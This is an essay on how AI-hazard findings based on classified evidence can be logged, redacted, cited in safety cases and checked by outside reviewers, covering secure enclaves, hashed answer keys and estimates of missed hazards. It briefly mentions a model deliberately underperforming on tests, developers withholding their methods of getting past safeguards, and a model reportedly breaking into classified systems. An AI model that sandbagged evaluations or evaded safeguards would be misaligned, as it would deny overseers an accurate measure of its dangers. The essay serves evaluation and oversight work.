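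Risk indicators, such as those NNSA gave Anthropic, are more specific. But they don't include the reason each one matters, so engineers can't easily work out the equivalent indicator when a new model allows a new kind of misuse.

If an agency cannot release the finding in any of these forms, it can put the finding in a classified annex, along with the full evidence. But the person who keeps the log may not be allowed to read the annex, and the log and annex can become inconsistent as models change. Each annex entry therefore needs the same number as the log entry it supports.

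### Tests that stand in for the secret

Government experts can also help design an unclassified test on the subject that worries them. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, explains that CAISSI and other government experts advised on the scope of DualChem, a recent chemistry test by Scale AI and CAISSI, and on how to categorise its questions. Sehwag, who leads the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could make a useful material or a harmful one.

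The researchers also measured uplift, the added ability a model gives its user. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help. A developer can record that result in its hazard log without a security clearance, and outside chemists can debate what it means.

As with the insulin study at Los Alamos, outsiders cannot tell whether DualChem covers the step that has stopped real attackers. They also cannot tell from the published description whether any kind of question came from secret knowledge, so the log should describe DualChem only as a chemistry skills test that government experts helped design.

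Sehwag also reports that models' severity ratings for dual-use questions agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. A developer that lets a model fill in the severity field of its hazard log should have a chemist check the result.

### The compilation rule

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a uniform system for classifying information. Under its compilation rule, officials may classify a collection of facts even if each fact is unclassified. LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, a page on a legal reference site, gives NASA's version of the rule. The collection must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate facts don't already reveal.

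A road closure, a hotel booking and a caterer's order might each be harmless, but together they could show when a secret visitor will arrive. The judge in the *Progressive* case reasoned similarly about public facts on the hydrogen bomb.

Hazard lists are especially likely to fall under this rule because engineers write them to connect facts. A useful list links each danger to its severity, the obstacle that limits attackers and the safeguard against it. If an agency has helped rank the entries, the order shows which dangers the agency fears most, which is one reason the government classified its ranking of biological agents. Anyone who compares successive versions of the list can also see what the agency may have learned in between.

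Two entries that an official has approved separately might together reveal a connection that neither reveals alone. A list of 40 hazards contains 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2), so the agency has to review the whole list before the developer may publish it, and again whenever the developer adds an entry.

The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company can therefore normally publish a list it compiled by itself from public sources, unless the list touches on nuclear weapons design. It may lose that freedom once an agency has added entries or changed their ranking. The company can protect itself by saving a dated copy of its own list before it asks for advice. The copy also records what the company knew beforehand, so a reviewer can later see what the agency contributed.

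The rule makes it especially hard to support a claim that a hazard log is complete. An agency can reduce the risk by releasing entries separately or under broad headings, but a reviewer looking for gaps needs the full list in one place, which the agency has the most reason to keep secret.

### One entry in three versions

An invented example shows which details remain when an agency prepares the same hazard log entry for different readers. Brackwell, an imaginary company, makes car park barriers that its technicians control with undocumented maintenance commands. A criminal gang plans to hold the barriers shut until the owners pay. An agency that secretly reads the gang's messages learns that the gang gave up because nobody could work out the commands. The agency then tests a developer's AI model and finds that an expert who needed three weeks to work out the commands alone needs only two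 days with the model.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, gives a good pattern for the claim in such an entry. Evaluators should identify the harmful outcome, the attacker and the means the attacker already has. They should then identify the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens, and the resulting change in, for example, speed or required expertise.

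| Field | For cleared readers | For the developer | For the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A named gang with ordinary hacking tools abandoned an attack on Brackwell barriers because it could not work out the maintenance commands. The model cuts that step from three weeks to two days for an expert. | Criminals with ordinary hacking tools have failed to attack building equipment because they could not work out undocumented commands. The model may remove this obstacle. | The model may help criminals interfere with building equipment. |
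| Severity | 300 car parks closed for two days, at a cost of $4 million | Moderate: hundreds of sites closed for days, with no injuries expected | Moderate |
| Confidence | 90% that the commands stopped the gang, and 60% that the model would get it past them | 90% for the obstacle, and 60% for the model's help | About even |
| Kind of source | Intercepted messages, an informant and the agency's test of the model | Two independent government sources and a government test | Government advice based partly on secret evidence |
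| Reviewer | Two named analysts | The agency, with a contact there | A government agency |
| Date | Messages from 3 to 9 March 2026, reviewed on 14 May | Reviewed in May 2026, with the next review due in November | 2026 |
| What would change the judgement | The gang finds another way in, Brackwell replaces the commands, or new tests show little help from the model | Manufacturers replace such commands, or new tests show little help from the model | New tests show little help from the model |

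The developer's version leaves out the gang, the manufacturer and the method of spying, but it keeps the obstacle, which is that the commands are undocumented. Engineers can design a test around that without knowing whose commands they are. A member of the public who reads only "interfere with building equipment" could not design that test or tell whether the developer had tested the right thing.

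The public version also combines two confidence estimates into one. The agency is 90% sure that the commands stopped the gang and, if they did, 60% sure that the model would get the gang past them, so it is 54% sure of both (0.9 × 0.6). If a later test raises the second estimate to 90%, the combined figure becomes 81%. But if the first estimate had been 60% and the second 90%, the combined figure would also have been 54%, and the same test result would not change it. A reader who sees only "about even" cannot tell how much the new test matters. The agency could probably publish both percentages, since they reveal little about its source.

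Exact dates are more dangerous, because if the gang saw that the evidence dated from 3 to 9 March, it could look up who had discussed the barriers that week and how. The developer doesn't need those dates, but it does need a date for the next review, because only the agency will notice if the gang changes its plans. Without a review date, an entry based on a single week's messages could stay in the log for years.

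Intelligence agencies are used to having to describe a source without exposing it. ODNI calls for guidance on how to describe sources at different levels of classification, partly to help the officers who decide what to release. Even "two independent government sources" may reveal too much if very few people could have known about the plan. The agency might then allow only "government reporting", and the developer should not assume that this is based on more than one source.

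The log also needs to note what the advice changed. Suppose the developer had already listed attacks on building equipment, with low severity and no mention of commands. The note would record that the agency supplied the obstacle and that the developer raised the severity to moderate. This is more informative than "reviewed by government experts", which would be true even if the agency had changed nothing.

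If an agency advises the developer to remove a hazard from the log, the developer should keep the entry and mark it as closed on the agency's advice. Someone can then reopen it when a more capable model appears. If the agency changes its own version of the log but can't yet explain why, it can ask the developer to mark the matching entry as under review.

### How a safety case should cite the entry

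The developer in the example can build an imaginary device with its own undocumented commands and ask volunteers with ordinary computer skills to work them out. Suppose 5 of 20 succeed without the model and 14 of 20 succeed with it. After the developer adds safeguards, 6 of another 20 volunteers succeed with the model.

A safety case would overstate the evidence if it claimed that "government experts have confirmed that our safeguards stop criminals from using the model against building equipment". The agency tested the model before the safeguards existed, so it confirmed nothing about them. The volunteers' results don't show that the safeguards stop criminals either. The success rate was 30% using the model with safeguards and 25% without the model, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 23 percentage points lower to 33 points higher. The test is good evidence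 that the safeguards reduced the model's help, but the remaining help could still be substantial. To narrow the interval to about ten points either way, the developer would need roughly 150 volunteers in each group.

A more careful safety case would keep the public evidence apart from the assumption that rests on the secret:

- "In 2026 a government agency advised us about this hazard. We added an obstacle to the entry and raised its severity from low to moderate."
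- "With safeguards, 6 of 20 volunteers using the model completed our test, compared with 5 of 20 without the model. The test was too small to rule out substantial help."
- "We assume that our test covers the obstacle that matters most to attackers. The agency's evidence for this is secret, and we have not seen it."

A reader can now ask what would happen if the assumption were false. If the developer has also tested the model on other steps of such an attack, its argument about this hazard may still hold. If it tested only the step the agency named, the whole argument depends on evidence the developer has never examined.

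The log should record the agency's confidence only for the claim the agency made. If a cleared expert is 90% sure that undocumented commands stopped a gang, that doesn't justify the developer being 90% sure that its safeguards work. Readers are more likely to make this mistake if the log cites the expert beside a claim about safeguards.

Readers can also count the same secret more than once. Three developers might list the same hazard because one agency warned all of them, and an outsider could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Within a single log, five entries might depend on one informant, and all would become doubtful if the informant proved unreliable. The developer could mark the entries that share a source, but the agency may not allow it, because the mark reveals a relationship between entries and could fall under the compilation rule.

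According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessments of AI companies, system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. A safety case should name the agency, the date and the version of the model it tested, or state that the agency asked to remain anonymous. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the advice concerned the model on sale or one from two years earlier.

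### Rules for withheld evidence

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

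That works well for a developer's own secrets, but for the car park entry the developer never had the gang's name or the intercepted messages, so it has nothing to redact or keep. Even if it published its whole version, readers would still lack the main evidence.

New York's RAISE Act also permits redactions. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let state officials ask for a developer's safety plan with redactions only where federal law required them, so the officials would have seen trade secrets but no classified information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

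Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most capable models. They also publish a summary if the public needs the information to assess or reduce the risks, but they may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets. The AI Office can check much that the public cannot. But an American company could not lawfully include US classified information in its report, so the AI Office would probably see, at most, the developer's version of the car park entry.

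CAISSI may soon give evaluators official advice on one part of the problem. On 24 November it published a draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The draft is open for comment until 22 February, so evaluators who have had to withhold test questions or results can still propose how others should report them.

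The most specific rules on withheld evidence are in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary standard for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

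A developer can leave a sensitive detail out of its report without losing points if it confirms there that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about it. For example, the developer could withhold its methods of getting past a model's safeguards while an institute vouches for how thorough they were. This is realistic because several developers already share many details of their tests with these institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

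Redacted material also has to remain informative. Each test needs at least one sample question and answer, and the developer may black out large parts as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues' example hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but gives the approximate length of the missing passages and places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. An agency could redact a log entry the same way, stating, for example, that it had removed two sources and one date.

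Two other criteria would fit easily into a hazard log. The developer should describe what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong and report any notable disagreement over how to interpret the results. In the car park example, the public entry would have to mention a second agency that thought the gang had lost interest, unless that fact was secret too. The report itself must also contain all the required information, so a developer gets no credit for pointing readers to another document.

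A good score under the standard is not evidence that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy every criterion even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to discover the flaws. When an independent party has seen information that readers have not, readers depend on that party to look for flaws in it.

The standard assumes that the developer holds the sensitive details and can hand them over. In the car park example, only the agency could hand them over, and it could not be the independent party for its own claim. It would have to show the messages to someone who held the right clearances, understood both the intelligence and the AI model, and had permission to publish a conclusion.

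## Who can check a conclusion that rests on secret evidence?

An agency cannot independently review its own secret evidence, so someone outside it has to. That person needs a security clearance, the agency's permission, and enough knowledge of both the threat and the AI model to recognise a mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI industry body, distinguishes between assessors who confirm a developer's work and those who apply independent methods. Someone confirming an agency's conclusion might read the messages it intercepted and judge whether they show that attackers gave up at a certain step. This kind of review can expose an exaggerated claim but is unlikely to reveal a hazard that nobody listed, because the reviewer starts from the list. Finding a missing hazard takes a separate search, preferably by people who have not seen the list.

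The table compares the reviewers who could lawfully see American secrets.

| Reviewer | Independence | Skill | Access | Freedom to publish a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cleared team | Low if it shares managers and sources with the first | High on threats, variable on AI | The same files as the first team | None without the agency's permission |
| Cleared outside scientists | High if the agency does not choose them | High in their own science | Whatever the agency shows them | The sponsor usually controls release |
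| Federally funded research centres | High towards AI companies, lower towards their sponsor | High, with their own secure facilities | Depends on the sponsor | Usually needs the sponsor's permission |
| Legislators | High, but often partisan | Low without expert staff | Briefings and committee requests | Very strong |
| Inspectors general | Fairly high, but the president can dismiss many of them | High on records and procedures | Nearly all of their agency's records | Can report to Congress, with a public version if the secrets allow |
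| Allied governments | High | High in a few countries | Their own intelligence and whatever the agency shares | Needs permission for shared secrets |

### Second teams and outside scientists

A review by a second team of cleared analysts is the quickest check to arrange. If the second team gets the same files and reaches the same conclusion without knowing the first team's answer, the first team probably did not make a careless mistake. Both teams could still be wrong if they trust the same unreliable informant.

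When outsiders check secret evidence, the choice of reviewers matters a great deal. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, use its secret files to challenge its estimates of Soviet aims and forces. Most members already believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and the panel concluded that it was. When the panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new submarine detection system that did not rely on sound, it suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. Many of the panel's claims about Soviet weapons turned out to be exaggerated.

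Suitable people are also hard to find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls skilled testers the scarcest resource in overseeing frontier models, and private companies employ more and more of them. An agency with one good team may be unable to staff a second.

Outside scientists with security clearances, such as those on the Drell panel, can judge secret evidence without their careers depending on the agency. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, chooses its own new members, so an agency cannot easily fill it with supporters. In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' secret research on how plutonium ages. It agreed that the plutonium cores of most American warheads should last at least 100 years, compared with earlier estimates of 45 to 60. NNSA released an unclassified summary, although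 the finding weakened the case for quickly building a factory to replace the cores.

Readers of that summary learned that qualified outsiders had found the conclusion sound, but not whether the laboratories had shown the outsiders everything. Physicists who can judge a warhead may also know little about how to get dangerous answers from a language model.

### Federally funded research centres

Federally funded research and development centres, such as Los Alamos and Livermore, are independently managed organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that other such centres check the NSA's work under Executive Order 14409, because no outside expert can currently catch the agency's errors.

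Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint research centres as assessors, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. A federal programme for approving cloud services, FedRAMP, already works in a similar way. The federation suggests four candidates:

- the National Security Engineering Center, run by the non-profit MITRE
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
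- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities, which would limit the cost and delay of adding another step. Their sponsor agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The federation concludes that they have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered.

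The proposal addresses the conflict of interest between assessors and AI companies but not the one inside the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds all four centres, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Staff there may hesitate to tell their main customer that it has chosen a bad threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes a possible Commerce Department research centre, which would be freer to disagree with the NSA.

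If one of these centres repeated the NSA's tests and got the same result, outsiders would have good reason to believe the agency had measured the model properly. But they would still not know whether the tests covered the right dangers, unless the centre was also allowed to criticise the tests.

Private assessors could do some of this work instead. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued in June that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

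### Legislators, inspectors general and allies

Members of Congress can receive classified information without a clearance because of their office, but their staff need one. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing.

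Most legislators cannot judge a technical conclusion and depend on agencies to brief them. Senator Warner's remark that Mythos had broken into classified systems alerted the public to a hazard but did not give them enough information to judge its severity. If a committee hears a secret conclusion and does not object, that shows elected overseers know about it but is only weak evidence that it is correct.

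Congress has not had full access to the rules for testing models. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition that asked for the White House's framework in September argued that legislators needed it while working on AI law. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a bill that would require independent audits of frontier systems, and another, on AI incidents, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders.

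An inspector general is better placed to find out how an agency reached its conclusion. This official works inside the agency, has a legal right to nearly all its records, and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. An inspector general could compare drafts of a secret hazard list, as GAO did for nuclear plants, and discover that someone had removed an entry without giving a reason. That would show that the procedure was faulty, but a weapons expert would still have to judge whether the entry belonged on the list. The job's independence is also fragile, as President Trump's dismissal of about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 showed.

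An allied government can contribute its own intelligence and scientists. Britain is the most obvious candidate, since a 1958 agreement allows it to exchange nuclear weapons information with the United States. UK AISI argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. But the institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. Ticong reports that Anthropic's refusal to submit Mythos 5.1 caused concern in the British government.

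Agreement between allies can be weaker evidence than it seems, because both may rely on the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments both claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came mainly from one Iraqi exile, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. German intelligence did not let American officers question him before the war. An allied reviewer therefore has to check whether its evidence is independent of the agency's.

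### Will the White House accord's auditors have clearances?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire their own external auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

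No published deadline requires an auditor to hold a clearance. Some large auditing and consulting firms already employ cleared staff. With the average wait for contractors, a specialist who applied for a Top Secret clearance on 31 December would receive it around the end of August 2027. The auditor's firm would also need a sponsor, and an ordinary audit contract with an AI company gives nobody a reason to sponsor it.

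Even a cleared auditor would find little secret evidence at the developer's offices, because the agency keeps it. To see it, the auditor would need the agency to agree that they had a need to know. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is well placed to arrange access because he chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies, and his office sets much of the government's clearance policy.

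An auditor without access to the secrets can confirm that the agency gave the advice, that the developer copied it correctly into the hazard log, and that the safeguards work in unclassified tests, but cannot confirm that the advice is right.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) warned that customers might mistake a narrow audit that leaves out major risks for a broader endorsement. Desai also pointed out that the accord does not define who can be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules for auditors. An audit report should at least identify the log entries that depend on evidence the auditor has not seen.

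### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. It could let an agency's secret questions meet a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. A manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signatures.
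2. The agency or the developer rents a computer with such a chip and starts the evaluation software. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to use.
4. The developer uploads its model, and the agency uploads its questions. Both must approve the code before it runs.
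5. The software runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down. The chip then destroys the temporary key.

The agency could receive every answer while the developer received only an overall score.

Each side also has to make sure that the other's code will not copy its secrets. Each could check this by reading the other's code, but that code may itself contain trade secrets. The software therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

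UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried a secure enclave in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

The PySyft trial protected no real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. UK AISI's researcher could see the model's design. Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code, according to Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The trial is good evidence that a company and a government body can agree on a procedure. But OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind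 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not achieve the central goal of protecting both sides' confidential material.

A 2026 pilot without UK AISI came much closer. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a research institute specialising in AI audits. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

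The protection was still incomplete. Rewriting all of Google's software in a form that AVERI could check would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report identifying the software that was running. An enclave's secrecy depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together to break it. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts, so an intelligence agency would probably insist on another host.

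The largest models need many chips, which creates further risks. For example, the timing of messages between the chips could reveal something about the model.

Neither trial used classified questions. Before one could, an agency would have to approve the enclave for classified information, and the agency might not accept encryption alone. NIST expects its research agreement with OpenMined to inform voluntary standards for AI evaluations.

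Even a perfect enclave would show only that a particular model got a certain score on questions the agency chose. The developer could not tell whether the questions were any good, so a cleared reviewer would have to examine them. Outsiders would also need proof that the developer had submitted the same model it sells. Beers and Toner list a safeguard against swapping models as a possible future feature.

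### Hashed answer keys

Another technical aid lets people score a test without seeing the correct answers. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing a test's questions in plain text and replacing each answer with its hash. Anyone can calculate the hash of a guess and see whether it matches, but there is no practical way to turn a hash back into the answer. The procedure has four steps:

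1. Several experts write questions on a sensitive subject. Each combines every answer with its question, hashes the result, and sends the questions and hashes to an organiser.
2. The organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts hash their own answers to these and return them.
3. The organiser keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree.
4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer can then put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches.

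The organiser never learns the answers. Including the question in each hash also prevents an attacker from using one table of hashed guesses on every question.

An attacker can still guess the answer. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hashing method that takes about a minute per guess on one core of a home computer. A yes-or-no answer would be safe for at most two minutes. If the answer were one of 10,000 known chemicals, a single core would need up to a week, but 1,000 cores would need only ten minutes. A language model could speed up the search by suggesting the likeliest answers first.

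A model's answer also has to match the experts' answer exactly. A model that answers "ethyl alcohol" would get no credit if the experts had written "ethanol". Hashed keys therefore suit questions with one short, standard answer, and such questions are a weak test of whether a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

The score itself may be wrong. A developer could misreport it, or the model might deliberately underperform on the test. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test, but they usually do not have access before release.

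The questions remain public and could show attackers where to look. Bricman cites al-Qaeda, which took an interest in biological weapons after its enemies repeatedly warned that such weapons were easy to make. Experts could hide the important questions among decoys, but this would make the score harder to interpret. If only 10 of 100 questions mattered, a model could score 90% and get all the important ones wrong, or score 10% and get them all right.

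When an agency publishes a hash, anyone whose guess matches it learns that government experts consider the guess correct, which is the kind of official confirmation that concerned the judge in the *Progressive* case. The agency also cannot withdraw a hash once people have copied it. Hashed keys are therefore much better suited to sensitive unclassified questions than to real secrets.

### Estimating what two teams missed

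Two panels with security clearances can compare their lists of hazards and use the overlap to estimate how many both have missed. This can also work if only one panel has clearances.

In this example with invented numbers, a cleared team and an uncleared team search separately for hazards in the same AI model. The cleared team finds 24 and the uncleared team finds 30, with 18 on both lists. Together they find 36 different hazards (24 + 30 − 18).

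The cleared team found 18 of the uncleared team's 30 hazards, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards that exist, its 24 hazards are 60% of the total, so the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. The usual formula gives the same answer:

24 × 30 / 18 = 40

The teams therefore missed about four hazards. With numbers this small, a rough 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 37 to 50, so they could have missed anywhere from one to 14.

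The uncleared team gives its list to the cleared team, which counts the matches in the secure room and releases only the totals. A reader without a clearance then has some evidence about how complete the combined list is, without learning any secret hazard.

The estimate depends partly on who counts the matches, because two entries might describe the same hazard in different words, or different hazards in similar words. If a stricter person counted only 15 matches, the estimate would rise to 48, with nine hazards missing. An agency that wanted its list to look complete could count doubtful pairs as matches, so an inspector general or another cleared outsider should repeat the count.

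The agency should also count the matches only once for each list. Bricman warns that someone who can change one answer and get a new total can work out whether the original answer was right. An uncleared team could delete one hazard and resubmit its list. If the matches fell from 18 to 17, the team would know the deleted hazard was on the secret list.

The estimate can be correct even if the uncleared team has no chance of finding some hazards. Suppose there are 40 hazards, ten of which are visible only to cleared people. The uncleared team finds the other 30. The cleared team finds 60% of each group, or 18 of the ordinary hazards and six of the secret ones. The counts are again 24 for the cleared team, 30 for the uncleared team and 18 found by both, and the estimate of 40 is correct.

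This works whatever the uncleared team's success rate. Let V be the number of hazards visible to everyone and S the number visible only to the cleared team. The cleared team finds a share p of both groups, and the uncleared team finds a share q of the visible ones. On average the cleared team finds p(V + S) hazards, the uncleared team finds qV, and pqV are on both lists. The estimate is then:

p(V + S) × qV / (pqV) = V + S

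p and q cancel out only because the cleared team finds secret hazards as readily as other hazards. If it found nine of the ten secret hazards, it would have 27 in all, and the estimate would be too high at 45. If it found only three, it would have 21, and the estimate would be too low at 35. The teams would appear to have missed two hazards when they had missed seven.

The estimate is far too low when both teams miss many of the same hazards. Suppose a new model created 20 further hazards that neither team thought to look for. The counts would not change, so the estimate would still be 40 when the true total was 60.

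Sharing ideas before the search also makes the lists look more complete than they are. An uncleared team that had studied the agency's risk indicators would tend to find the same hazards as the cleared team. If its 30 hazards included all 24 that the cleared team found, the estimated total would be 30, and the teams would appear to have missed none.
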